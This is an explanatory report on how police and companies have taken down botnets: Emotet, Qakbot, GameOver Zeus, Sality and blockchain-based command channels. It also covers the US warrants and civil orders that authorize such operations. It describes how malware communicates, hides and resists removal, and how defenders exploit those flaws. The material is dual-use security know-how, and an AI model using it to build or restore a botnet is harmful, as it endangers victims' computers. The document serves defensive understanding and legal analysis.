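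The routine did not remove malware that Emotet's customers had installed. TrickBot, for example, is a separate program with its own operators, so cutting Emotet off from its servers does not affect TrickBot. To remove it, the police would have had to find and delete software that Emotet's update system did not manage. The US authorities also set a legal limit on the operation, which the Justice Department said covered only information that Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' own information.

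A victim who also had TrickBot therefore still had it after 25 April. Krebs on Security had warned in January that some victims might have to rebuild their computers completely. In November 2021, a new version of Emotet began to spread through computers infected with TrickBot, according to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2021).

### Why police waited three months

The BKA has only partly explained the delay. It told the news site BleepingComputer that it could not provide more information during the investigation. When SearchSecurity later asked, a spokesperson pointed to the agency's January announcement, which said the police needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and to let users clean their computers completely. Hasherezade and Segura had suggested a similar reason, that administrators needed time to examine their machines and check for other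 infections.

The explanation fits the way police found victims. A computer appeared in their logs only if its copy of Emotet contacted their servers. If the police had deleted Emotet at once, they would have lost this signal, and many owners might never have learned they had been infected or that other malware could still be on their machines. This justifies some delay, but it doesn't explain why the delay had to be three months.

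It is also uncertain whether the shutdown covered computers in the United States, as WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), an alert for water utilities, pointed out. Newman told the court about the new keys and server list but did not mention a later deletion. If American computers received the same file as other computers, the deletion routine would have run on them too. BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* (2021) noted a debate in Germany over whether the law allowed the police to remove the malware at all.

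### How victims found out

Warnings about infected computers went to their owners the usual way for sinkhole data, through national response teams (in Germany, the BSI) and internet providers. People whose passwords Emotet had stolen needed a separate warning, because thieves could still use the passwords after the malware was gone. Dutch investigators found 600,000 email addresses with passwords, and the Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether their address was in the stolen data. The BKA had also secured a database of stolen logins. RHRK (2021), the computing center of a German university, received a list of its affected accounts from a response team. It emailed the account holders to say it would block any account whose password they had not changed by a deadline.

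The FBI told more than 20 American hosting providers that Emotet's operators had compromised over 45 IP addresses on their networks. Its representatives abroad warned authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of other compromised addresses.

### Searches in Ukraine

Ukrainian police released a video of a raid on a home in which officers seized computers, cash and what appeared to be bars of gold or silver. They said they had identified two Ukrainian citizens who kept Emotet's infrastructure running. Bertram mentions searches involving one suspect and two witnesses, whom investigators then questioned.

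Unnamed sources told Krebs on Security that police had arrested several suspects in Europe, but the Dutch investigators later told Computable that there had been no arrests yet. They thought the first arrests were close and would probably take place outside the Netherlands. Their account is more reliable, since they worked on the case, and Bertram's summary of the investigation in July 2022 lists searches and interviews but no arrests. At least one of the people who managed Emotet's code before the takedown continued to do so in the years after it, according to US court records described in CNN's *FBI steps up search for members of cybercrime group* (2023).

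## How did the FBI use Qakbot's own commands to shut it down in 2023?

Police got into Emotet because its operators had moved two of their main control servers to the Netherlands. Two and a half years later, the FBI shut down Qakbot, another loader, without needing to control its main server. The FBI already had the operators' encryption keys and used them to send orders to the infected computers that relayed Qakbot's traffic. These orders cut the relays off from the operators and made them pass an uninstaller to the other infected computers. An FBI agent described the plan in an affidavit of 21 August 2023, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) later published.

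### A loader paid out of ransoms

Qakbot appeared around 2007 as a banking trojan. By 2023 its administrators were charging ransomware gangs such as Conti, REvil and Black Basta for access to the computers it had infected. It spread mainly by email. *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) describes an add-on that copied victims' Outlook messages and address books, which made the next round of spam more convincing. The security firm Reliaquest attributed nearly a third of the loader activity it saw in the first half of 2023 to Qakbot, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

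Qakbot's administrators took a share of each ransom, usually 10%. The FBI's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) shows how investigators matched one such payment. In October 2022 an associate wrote in a chat that the fee on 15.61359 bitcoin was 1.561359. That exact amount arrived the same day at an address an administrator had given in the chat, and a file called payments.txt on an administrator's computer listed it beside a New York law firm. The share could be much larger. Of the 143.5 bitcoin that reached an address linked to Black Basta in September 2022, the Qakbot side received 63.14, or 44%.

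The administrators' records show fees on about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. The FBI told the court that it had identified hundreds of victims, with losses in the tens of millions of dollars. Eight days later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* put the total damage at hundreds of millions. The lower estimate is better supported because it covers only identified victims, but it is probably too low for the same reason.

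### Relays on victims' own computers

Qakbot's servers formed three tiers, as Emotet's did, but the first tier consisted of ordinary infected computers. The administrators turned some of their bots into relays by installing an extra software module, called "supernode", on them. Tiers 2 and 3 were servers that the administrators rented outside the United States. Tier 2 passed encrypted traffic along, and the Tier 3 server controlled the botnet.

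In mid-June 2023 the FBI counted 853 active relays in 63 countries, according to *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), its joint advisory with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Most such relays were on home internet connections (Team Cymru, *Visualizing Qakbot Infrastructure Part II*, 2023). The administrators changed them often, which made blocklists of their addresses less useful (Lumen, *Qakbot retool reinfect recycle*). The companies that rented out the servers in the other two tiers ignored abuse complaints.

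Each copy of Qakbot carried a list of 10 to 20 relay addresses. Every one to four minutes, the infected computer tried them in turn until one answered, and could then exchange messages with the Tier 3 server through that relay. Because the computers checked in so often, the administrators or a customer could install ransomware on a machine almost as soon as they decided to. Anyone who took over the relays would also hear from most of the running bots within minutes.

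### Inside the administrators' computers

The FBI had been investigating Qakbot since 2011, according to The Record's *US, European agencies dismantle Qakbot network used for ransomware and scams*. In May 2022, someone using the name "admin" asked an FBI informant to find phone numbers for companies hit by ransomware. The informant supplied numbers that reached two undercover agents, one posing as the owner of a Chicago law firm and the other as an officer of a Virginia clothing company. Callers tried to extort both agents. The informant's first fee, about $150 in bitcoin, came from a group of addresses that the FBI had linked to Qakbot.

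The FBI also got into computers that the administrators used and into one of their control servers. The agent who applied for the uninstaller warrant did not explain how, and told the court only that the investigation had given the FBI a thorough understanding of the botnet and the keys that encrypted its traffic.

The administrators' computers led investigators to other parts of the business. The FBI's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) identifies eight support servers at four hosting companies in the United States. One ran twelve virtual computers, each with a different antivirus program, apparently so the administrators could check whether new versions of Qakbot would escape detection. Another seems to have held 333 gigabytes of data from a victim company's mail server. The FBI used ordinary warrants for these servers, requiring the hosting companies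 to hand over complete copies without telling the customer.

### The four steps

The FBI's plan for the botnet itself ran as follows:

1. The FBI identifies the computers that are currently working as Tier 1 relays.
2. An FBI computer contacts each relay, using commands built into Qakbot and the operators' keys, and orders it to replace its supernode module with one made by the FBI. The new module contains a new encryption key, so the administrators can no longer communicate with the relay.
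3. The FBI orders each relay to send its traffic to an FBI server instead of to Tier 2.
4. Infected computers call in as usual, but the relays now connect them to the FBI server, which tells them to download the uninstaller.

The FBI could do this because Qakbot's bots could not identify who sent their instructions and carried out any that arrived in the right form with the right encryption. The security company Secureworks, which was watching the operators' servers, also found that a replacement server needed a certificate to sign its messages, and inferred that the authorities had obtained one (*Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot*). Conficker's defenders, by contrast, could never send commands to that worm because they lacked its creators' key.

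If the FBI and its partners had only seized the rented servers, the administrators could have rented others and told the relays where to find them. Changing the key in step 2 prevented this, which is presumably why it came before the redirection in step 3. The keys also reduced the work, because the FBI only had to contact several hundred relays, and the other infected computers then connected to it.

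### How the uninstaller stopped Qakbot

Eckardt works for G DATA Advanced Analytics, a German security firm that tracked Qakbot by collecting whatever its servers sent out. The firm received the FBI's file late on 25 August. It was built on 16 August, five days before the judge signed the warrant, and contained little beyond the code needed to stop Qakbot.

The FBI's file shut Qakbot down with one of the malware's own commands. Different parts of Qakbot exchanged messages through a named pipe, a channel that Windows provides for programs on the same computer. Qakbot calculated the pipe's name from the computer's name, the user's name and the disk's serial number, so the name differed on each machine. The FBI's file repeated the calculation, opened the pipe and sent the shutdown command.

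Coreflood's stop command had worked only until the next reboot, but Qakbot did not come back after a restart. While running, Qakbot deleted its program file and the registry entry that started it automatically, so that a disk scan would find neither. It restored both when the user shut the computer down. Qakbot's own shutdown command skipped this step, probably because its developers had meant the command for updates, when a newer copy would already be running. The FBI's "uninstaller" therefore had little to delete. Once it ended the running program, no copy remained on the disk to start it again.

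Eckardt found two cases in which it would fail. The file would crash on some older Windows computers, which lacked a Microsoft software component it needed. Versions of Qakbot from before November 2022 also did not recognize the type of command that delivered the file. In G DATA's tests, such a bot returned an error and the server kept resending the command. Eckardt considered the remaining infections relatively harmless, since these bots would find either no working server or one that the police controlled.

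### The limits in the warrant

The judge issued the warrant at 11:40 a.m. on the day the FBI applied for it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023). The FBI applied under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), which lets one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. The uninstaller would also go to computers abroad, which the warrant did not cover.

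On American computers, agents could copy Qakbot data such as its encryption keys, server lists, and the IP addresses and routing information of infected machines. They could not collect the content of anyone's files or communications, or change anything on a computer beyond what the affidavit described. The FBI server was to be a "dead end" that passed nothing on. The government sought a separate court order to record the address of each computer that connected to it, so that the FBI could notify the owner.

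The FBI also told the court that its files would not remove other malware, including ransomware and password-stealing programs that Qakbot had already installed. It said it had tested both files extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure they would not harm the victims' computers or other software. The affidavit mentions no outside review, so the court had to rely on the FBI's word. Eckardt's analysis later supported the FBI's claim about the uninstaller, but the relay module does not seem to have had a similar public examination.

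The warrant was valid for 14 days from 21 August. Distribution began on 25 August, so the FBI had about ten days to reach American computers. In the Emotet case the FBI asked for two more weeks, but the court papers listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware* include no extension for Qakbot.

Owners would normally have received a copy of the warrant at once. The judge let the FBI delay notice by 30 days because the agent had argued that news of the search would reach the administrators, who could then destroy evidence, warn others or flee. An FBI official told reporters that a user would not have noticed the operation. The Justice Department announced the takedown on 29 August, before the 30 days were up.

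### From 25 August

Secureworks detected the first deliveries of the uninstaller at 23:27 UTC on Friday 25 August. At about the same time, the operators' servers stopped responding, and new ones replaced some of them. The United States led the operation, which the FBI called Duck Hunt, with France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia. According to Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023), Eurojust hosted a meeting to share evidence and prepare the action, while Europol compared the data with other criminal cases and paid for operational meetings.

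The partners seized 52 servers, according to Help Net Security's *Qakbot botnet disrupted, malware removed from 700,000+ victim computers* (2023). Of the servers taken offline in Europe, 22 were in the Netherlands, eight in Germany and six in France, according to Security Delta's *Biggest global botnet Qakbot dismantled in multinational cyber takedown*. Investigators also recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other login details. People could check for theirs on Have I Been Pwned, a free website that collects data from breaches, or on a Dutch police site.

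The FBI also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. On an administrator's computer, agents had found wallet details in a file named license.txt, hidden in a folder that normally holds Windows updates. They obtained a warrant for 20 wallets and told the court that FBI staff would seize the funds online without third-party help. Moving a wallet's funds requires its private keys or the phrase that restores them, so the FBI must have had the operators' keys or phrases. Of the eleven addresses that the FBI described to the court as examples, five had been empty since 22 June, with most of the money gone to exchanges outside the United States.

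Qakbot's spam had also stopped around 22 June, so the botnet had gained few new victims by email in the two months before the uninstaller went out. According to Team Cymru, the operators usually took a long break each summer and returned in September. The takedown therefore came shortly before they would probably have resumed sending spam.

### How many computers received the uninstaller?

The Justice Department has not published the number of computers that downloaded the uninstaller. Its announcement and its page for victims, which it last updated in May 2025, both describe the uninstaller but don't give a count. The warrant required officers to file an inventory after the search, but that part is blank in the published copy, which dates from the day of issue. The FBI server recorded the address of every computer that connected to it, so the bureau could probably produce at least a rough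 count.

The figure that usually appears in its place is 700,000, including about 200,000 computers in the United States. Help Net Security reported that the authorities had removed Qakbot from more than 700,000 computers. The Justice Department said only that the FBI had identified that many computers that appeared to have been infected. Even the period that the number covers is uncertain:

| Source | What the 700,000 counts |
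|---|---|
| FBI affidavit | Computers with an active infection between September 2022 and 15 June 2023 |
| Krebs on Security | Infections "in the past year alone" |
| Shadowserver Foundation | Infections in the operators' database from July 2019 to August 2023 |

The Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) is the most informative of these, because the FBI had given the foundation data from the operators' database to pass on to network owners. The foundation warned that some of the "victims" were probably security researchers who had deliberately infected test machines. But the affidavit is a sworn statement, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two periods. On either account, 700,000 is a cumulative total over at least nine months, like the 1.6 million in the Emotet case.

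The number of computers infected on 25 August was therefore probably much smaller. CISA and FBI wrote that "thousands" of Windows computers were infected at any given time. Krebs on Security reported, without citing a source, that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of machines. That range is plausible but hard to reconcile with the FBI's statement to the court that about 200,000 American computers appeared to be currently infected. The agencies may have been using "infected" in different senses.

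Because the uninstaller stopped Qakbot at once, the authorities did not have the months of sinkhole data that had helped them find Emotet's victims. Instead, on the night of 7 September, Shadowserver sent national response teams and the owners of affected networks a single report based on the operators' records, and urged them to look for other malware as well. Uninstalling Qakbot ended the infections sooner, but warning victims then depended on the criminals having kept good records, and some infections were four years old by the time anyone received a warning.

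### What remained without arrests

The Justice Department declined to say whether police had questioned or arrested anyone, and its announcement mentions no arrests. The US State Department offered a reward for information on the operators' whereabouts, which suggests the authorities had not caught them.

The operators had lost their bots, many of their servers and a good part of their money, but they presumably still had Qakbot's source code and their contacts among the ransomware gangs. The keys the FBI had used worked only for the old botnet. If the operators built a new version with new keys and spread it by email, the FBI could not send it commands until it had found those keys too. Secureworks cautiously forecast that the takedown would "hinder" attempts to regain control, and The Record noted that Emotet had resurfaced after a similar operation.

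Customers who had already used Qakbot to install their own malware kept their access to the victims' networks after the takedown. US authorities did not announce charges against the man they describe as Qakbot's leader, a Russian national, until May 2025.

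## How can a botnet with no central server be taken down?

The FBI could stop Qakbot through several hundred relays because every other infected computer took its orders through them. A peer-to-peer botnet has no such group of relays, because its infected computers pass orders directly to one another, as Conficker's could from 2009. Defenders can isolate these computers by corrupting the lists they keep of one another, as they did with GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Sality in August 2026.

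### How orders travel between infected computers

Each infected computer, or peer, stores the addresses of some of the others and contacts them at intervals. The operator issues an order by giving it to a few peers, which pass it on until it has spread through the network. GameOver Zeus's operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours, according to *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014), an FBI agent's statement to a federal court.

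A botnet with no central server depends on the minority of infected computers that accept connections from outside. Most home and office computers sit behind a router or firewall that refuses such connections, so they can only connect outward. In Sality, the reachable computers were known as super peers. GameOver Zeus's operators chose several thousand "proxy nodes", apparently favoring computers that had been infected for a long time and were usually online.

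Seizing some of the machines achieves little. If every infected computer keeps the addresses of 20 others and police remove half of all the machines at random, the chance that a given remaining computer loses all 20 contacts is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if police removed 90% of the machines, only about 12% of the rest would lose every contact, and the others could go on exchanging addresses and orders. The machines also belong to victims in many countries, so police could hardly seize them on that scale.

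The lists are also the weak point. Owners switch off, clean or replace their computers, so each peer has to keep dropping dead addresses and accepting new ones. If a peer doesn't check who is behind a new address, defenders can give it the address of a sinkhole.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

GameOver Zeus, a descendant of the Zeus malware that Avalanche had distributed, appeared around September 2011 and stole banking logins. If the bank asked for a one-time code, the operators could request it from the victim on a fake page and use it immediately. The largest known theft was a wire transfer of $6,984,672 from a regional bank in Florida to an account in Switzerland. Peterson put total US losses at more than $100 million. Researchers estimated that the malware had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, about 250,000 of them active at any given time.

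The FBI planned to cut three channels. Two were the peers and the proxy nodes, which relayed commands outward and carried stolen data back to the operators' servers. The third was a fallback, a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 new domain names a week. Each infected computer checked these names at least once a week, and whenever its peer list fell below 25. It started at a random name, tried the names in turn until one responded, and downloaded a new peer list from it. Emptying the peer lists would therefore have sent the computers to the generated domains, where the operators could have supplied new peers, so the FBI had to control those domains first.

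The government blacked out the methods for the first two channels in the public copy of Peterson's declaration because it did not want other malware designers to learn from them. The security company CrowdStrike gave technical help with the 2014 operation and later carried out the Sality operation. Its *Peer Pressure* (2026) classifies both as peer list manipulation.

The declaration does explain the third channel. Registries in the United States ran five of the six domain endings that the algorithm used, so the government asked the court to order them to redirect the generated names to a substitute server. The sixth ending was Russia's, which an American court could not control, so the government asked the court to order the largest American internet providers to block their customers' requests for those names.

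This second order covered a gap. If the endings were spread evenly through the list, about 167 of each week's names were Russian. An operator who registered one of them would have regained contact with about one infected computer in a thousand, because a computer that started elsewhere in the list would have reached a redirected name first and stopped there. Registering all 167 would have restored contact with about one in six. But the providers' block protected only their own customers, and about three quarters of the infected computers were outside the United States.

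The government filed its request in secret because the operators had repeatedly updated the botnet after researchers tried to sinkhole it or published its weaknesses. The court granted a temporary restraining order on 28 May 2014 and later revised its terms several times, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction*. Police from Canada, Ukraine, Japan and eight other countries, along with Europol's cybercrime center, joined the American authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

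A Justice Department lawyer later told the judge that connecting infected computers to the substitute server had freed 350,000 of them. That is more than the 250,000 estimated to be active at one time, but it is plausible because more computers would have come online over the following days. The FBI collected the computers' IP addresses but did not look at what was on them, and the owners still had to remove the malware.

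At the same time, the FBI's foreign partners planned to seize servers in Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan used for Cryptolocker, ransomware that GameOver Zeus often installed. Tests showed that Cryptolocker had to reach a control server before it could encrypt files, so blocking its domain names would protect computers it had infected but not yet encrypted. Peterson acknowledged in a footnote that victims whose files were already encrypted would no longer be able to pay for the key. He expected few such victims, since the ransom note gave them only 72 hours to pay.

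### Sality, 31 August 2026

Sality is older than GameOver Zeus and outlived it by years. It appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files or shared drives. It later became a peer-to-peer botnet but kept spreading the same way, so its operator did not need phishing emails to find new victims.

Sality's only function was to install other malware. For the past eight years this was mainly EggJagger, which replaces any cryptocurrency address a victim copies with the operator's, so that the victim pays the operator instead. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger brought in at least 12.1 million rubles (about $150,000), a small sum for a botnet of this age. The operator also occasionally used the botnet for attacks. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality flooded a Ukrainian web forum where people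 were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

Three figures describe Sality's size, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines at the botnet's peak |
| More than 11 million | IP addresses linked to it over its lifetime |
| More than 15,000 | Machines receiving malware through it just before the takedown |

The first two figures come from Europol, as reported in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Only the third, from CrowdStrike, measures what the operation could achieve. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* also treats the larger figures as historical.

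**Replacing the lists.** Every 40 minutes, each Sality machine checked whether the super peers on its list were still online. Those that answered gained reputation, and those that kept failing to answer eventually dropped off the list. CrowdStrike used this routine to invalidate the real super peers and put its own sinkholes in their place. It started with the super peers because they passed orders to the other machines. It could not contact most of the others, which sat behind firewalls or routers, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their routine checks. The sinkhole then cleared the real peers from each machine's list.

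Sality allowed this because it accepted any reachable machine that answered in the right form. Its operator could not easily fix the flaw, because a corrected version would have had to infect the same program files as the old one and would have split the botnet in two. GameOver Zeus's operators, by contrast, could have sent out a repaired version within a day, so the FBI had to keep its plan secret and act on all three channels.

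The malware checked the signature on any file it was told to install, so defenders without the operator's private key could not have sent it an uninstaller the way the FBI had with Qakbot. They could cut the infected machines off from the botnet, but the malware and anything it had already installed stayed on them. The malware can presumably still infect program files on other computers.

Europol had helped police identify and take down parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017. In the weeks before the final action, the partners held weekly calls to coordinate. US authorities led the operation, and the Department of Justice, the FBI and the Defense Department's criminal investigators seized domains in the United States. Police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

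These domains hosted the malware that Sality-infected machines were ordered to download, but did not control the peer-to-peer network. Some belonged to websites the operator had hacked. The last orders before the takedown listed nine download addresses, several disguised as images or PDF files. Taking the domains down mattered because a machine CrowdStrike had isolated could still have downloaded the file if it had already received the order.

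The Shadowserver Foundation is using data from CrowdStrike's sinkholes to alert the owners of infected machines. The two organizations worked with the police through a Europol program for outside experts.

CrowdStrike, which ran the operation, says the isolated machines are permanently cut off, but the openness that let the defenders into the network could also let the operator back in. The result may therefore depend on how long CrowdStrike keeps its sinkholes running. Police announced no arrests. The operator remains unidentified, though CrowdStrike places the group in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

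### Control addresses on a blockchain

Operators can keep a central server and still avoid the registries by changing where infected machines look up its address. This problem arose with Kimwolf, one of four botnets that the United States, Canada and Germany acted against in March 2026. The four had taken over more than three million internet-connected devices, according to *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (Kitson, 2026).

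The largest were Aisuru and Kimwolf, which criminals used to flood websites and networks with traffic, sometimes to extort money. Akamai, which protects websites from such attacks, estimates that the two controlled one to four million devices. Court documents allege that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf more than 25,000. Attacks exceeded 30 terabits per second, enough to disrupt internet providers as well as their customers. Akamai helped disrupt the control servers from late 2025. It also credits 20 other organizations with helping, including PayPal and Sony's games division, as well as the German federal police and three Canadian police forces.

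Kimwolf's operators had moved from ordinary domain names to the Ethereum Name Service, a directory kept on a blockchain, which is a shared record that thousands of computers copy. Whoever holds a name's private key can point it to a new server when the old one goes offline. No registry can suspend the name or hand it to the police, because no single company controls the record. But the infected devices still have to read the record and then connect to an ordinary server. Defenders can take down that server, though the operators can replace it. Defenders can also ask the services that devices use to read the blockchain to refuse the request.

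A blockchain may be only one of a botnet's command channels. Glassworm, which targeted software developers, used a blockchain, the file-sharing network BitTorrent, Google Calendar and rented servers. CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four on 26 May 2026, according to TechRadar (2026). As with GameOver Zeus, leaving one channel open could have let the operators restore the others.

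### What a court can still reach

Criminals who run a botnet without a central control server still have to organize their work, and this leaves evidence that courts can obtain. The FBI identified Evgeniy Bogachev, a leader of the GameOver Zeus group, partly through a copy of a server in Britain, obtained through mutual legal assistance. The server held a ledger of hundreds of fraudulent transfers and a help desk for reporting faults in the botnet. Investigators also used a US search warrant to obtain the login records of an online account in Bogachev's name. Peterson reported thousands of cases in which the same IP addresses had been used to log in to the British server or its websites.

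A federal grand jury charged Bogachev, but he lived in Russia, and the Justice Department did not announce his arrest. Operators are easier to arrest when they travel. When the department asked a court in 2017 to approve measures against Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, it noted that the defendant had left Russia to spend several weeks in Spain.

Courts can also issue orders to companies that a botnet depends on, including registries, internet providers and the hosts of its malware. When a foreign registry is out of reach, as Russia's was in 2014, a court can at least order domestic providers to block the domain names. Names recorded on a blockchain are harder to seize. A court can order the holder of the key to give up a name, but if that person is unknown or abroad, there is no one else it can order to do so.

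No company can hand over the peer lists, because they are spread across the victims' computers. A court can authorize defenders to change them, but the change works only if the malware accepts it. Sality did not check the identity of its peers. If a future botnet checked, and kept its private keys secure, a court order alone would not let defenders add themselves to its lists. They would have to find another flaw or catch the operator.

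## Which national laws authorize a takedown?

Taking over someone else's server or changing data on a stranger's computer is a crime in most countries unless a law permits it. Police who find a technical way into a botnet need legal authority for each action they take inside it. In the United States, they combine criminal warrants with civil lawsuits, and companies such as Microsoft also bring lawsuits. German investigators based the court order for Emotet on a combination of older powers, and in November 2026 the German parliament gave the federal police explicit powers. Dutch police have had the legal power to hack computers since 2019.

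### Warrants in the United States

American agents can seize a server or a domain name with a warrant. An agent swears to the facts in an affidavit, and a federal judge issues the warrant if those facts establish probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the property is evidence of a crime or that criminals used it to commit one. Agents then serve the warrant on the hosting company or the domain's registry, without accessing victims' computers.

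To run a sinkhole, the government also needs a pen register order, because the sinkhole records the addresses of the computers that contact it. The court must grant the order if a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. Each order lasts up to 60 days and can be renewed. It covers routing and addressing information but not the content of communications, so it doesn't cover stolen passwords that an infected computer sends to the sinkhole.

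To search or change the victims' computers, agents need a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until late 2016 a judge could, with few exceptions, issue one only for property inside the judge's own district, while a botnet's victims are spread over most of the country's 94 districts. In 2013 a judge in Houston refused to let the FBI hack a computer whose location it didn't know, partly because nothing showed that the computer was in his district. The Justice Department proposed a change to the rule later that year. The Supreme Court adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect on 1 December 2016.

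Rule 41(b)(6) now lets one judge authorize remote searches outside the district in two situations. One is that somebody has used technology to hide where the computer is. The other, in part (B), was written with botnets in mind and has these conditions:

1. The investigation concerns the section of US computer-crime law that covers damage to computers, including damage done by sending malicious code.
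2. The computers to be searched are "protected computers", which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet, and somebody has damaged them without authorization.
3. They are in five or more districts.

The judge must also sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. The usual warrant requirements still apply, including probable cause and a 14-day time limit. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, electronically if necessary, but the judge can let them delay this, as happened with Qakbot.

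### The dispute over Rule 41

The Justice Department argued that the amendment only determined which judge agents could ask for a warrant. Without it, agents fighting a botnet might have had to convince 94 judges of the same facts.

Google, civil liberties groups and Senator Ron Wyden thought it did much more. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched, whereas a botnet warrant describes thousands of places by something they have in common. The people whose computers the FBI would enter are victims, not suspects, and a badly written government file could crash a hospital's machines. Opponents also objected that Congress never voted on the change, because changes to the federal rules take effect unless Congress stops them. Wyden tried to get the Senate to block or delay it on 30 November 2016, the last possible day, but another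 senator objected.

The standard for a warrant stayed the same, as the department said, but removing the need for 94 applications made a new kind of operation practical. In 2011 the FBI uninstalled Coreflood only from the computers of victims who had consented in writing. In 2023 a single warrant took the place of consent for every American computer infected with Qakbot.

The FBI moved in that direction gradually. It first used the new provision in a large botnet case in April 2017, against Kelihos. That warrant let it redirect infected computers to a substitute server and record their addresses. In April 2021 it went into hundreds of American Microsoft Exchange mail servers and deleted web shells, small scripts that let hackers control the servers. Agents first saved a copy of each script as evidence.

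The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but not deleting, so agents have to treat the removal of malware as a form of seizure or as a step in carrying out the search. That reading is reasonable, since malware is an instrument of crime and the device's owner has no use for it. Courts have had little occasion to test it, because hardly anyone has a reason to sue over losing malware. The feared damage has not occurred in any case made public, but these warrants depend heavily on the FBI's own testing.

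### Civil injunctions and the Avalanche order

A seizure warrant works for a domain name that someone has registered. Most names on the Avalanche list had not been registered yet, so there was nothing to seize. The Justice Department therefore used a civil lawsuit to have a court tell registries what to do with names that might be registered in the coming year.

Two statutes from the 1980s allow such a suit. Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the Attorney General can sue to stop ongoing or imminent fraud, including fraud against banks. 18 U.S.C. 2521 allows the same for illegal interception of communications. Both let the judge issue a restraining order or take "such other action" as is warranted to prevent continuing and substantial injury. Malware that steals banking passwords tends to fall under both statutes, since it intercepts what the victim types and uses it to commit fraud.

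The Avalanche case went through these stages:

1. The department filed its sealed complaint against the two administrators in the federal court for western Pennsylvania two days before the action day, with the FBI's sworn declaration as evidence.
2. The judge considered the request without hearing the defendants, because a warning would have let them move their customers to new names. A temporary restraining order of this type lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.
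3. The order had its practical effect on the registries. Nobody expected the administrators to obey an American judge, but the companies that run endings such as .com are in the United States and had to comply.
4. Once the servers were down, secrecy no longer mattered. The defendants in such a case receive notice and can contest a preliminary injunction, which replaces the temporary order and lasts until the case ends. Botnet operators almost never appear.

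Civil orders suit botnets because they can govern future conduct and the court can revise them as the operators react, as it did repeatedly with GameOver Zeus. A warrant, by contrast, authorizes one search or seizure within days. The government also doesn't have to identify or arrest anyone before getting a civil order. Federal courts disagree on whether it must show probable cause or prove that fraud is more likely than not.

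One weakness is that the statutes cover fraud and interception but not hacking as such, so a botnet that only floods websites with traffic may fall outside them. In 2015 the department asked Congress to extend them to other botnets, but the proposal failed. The other weakness is that nobody in court represents people whose domain names are on the list by mistake, and a judge cannot check 800,000 names in a day or two. In the Avalanche case, the prosecutors, not the court, protected people like the owner of arbres.com, by sorting the registered names by hand.

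### Microsoft's lawsuits

A company can't apply for a warrant, but it can sue. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for control of 277 domain names that served Waledac, a spam botnet, and it has used this method many times since. It usually sues "John Does", people whose names it doesn't know, claiming that they broke the federal computer-crime law, which lets victims sue for damages, and that they misused its trademarks, for instance by making malware look like part of Windows.

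As in the government's cases, the judge first hears only one side. If the judge grants the request, the registries must point the domain names at servers Microsoft controls. Orders to companies that have done nothing wrong rest partly on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective. Microsoft then notifies the defendants by email and on a public website. When they fail to answer, it asks for a default judgment, which can make the transfer permanent.

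Microsoft sees infections on a vast number of Windows computers and can move faster than a criminal investigation. It also chooses its own targets and has no duty to coordinate with others. After it acted against the Citadel banking malware in 2013, the Swiss researcher behind the malware-tracking site abuse.ch complained that Microsoft had taken more than 300 domains he was already sinkholing. He also reported that Microsoft's servers were sending new settings to infected computers around the world to let them reach antivirus websites again. This probably helped the victims, but it meant a company was changing settings on computers far outside the country whose court had authorized its action.

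### The No-IP case

The address of a home internet connection often changes, which makes it hard to reach a security camera or small server from outside. No-IP, a service of the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives users a fixed name under one of its domains and updates the address behind it. Criminals used No-IP to keep in contact with infected computers. Microsoft counted more than 18,000 malicious names and said that the malware families Bladabindi and Jenxcat relied on No-IP in 93% of infections.

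On 26 June 2014, after hearing only from Microsoft, a federal judge in Nevada put the company in charge of answering lookups for 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft meant to send the malicious names to a sinkhole and pass the others through. When it took over on 30 June, its servers couldn't handle the lookups, and legitimate names stopped working too. No-IP said the outage affected about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers. If both companies' figures are right, roughly one name in 200 was malicious.

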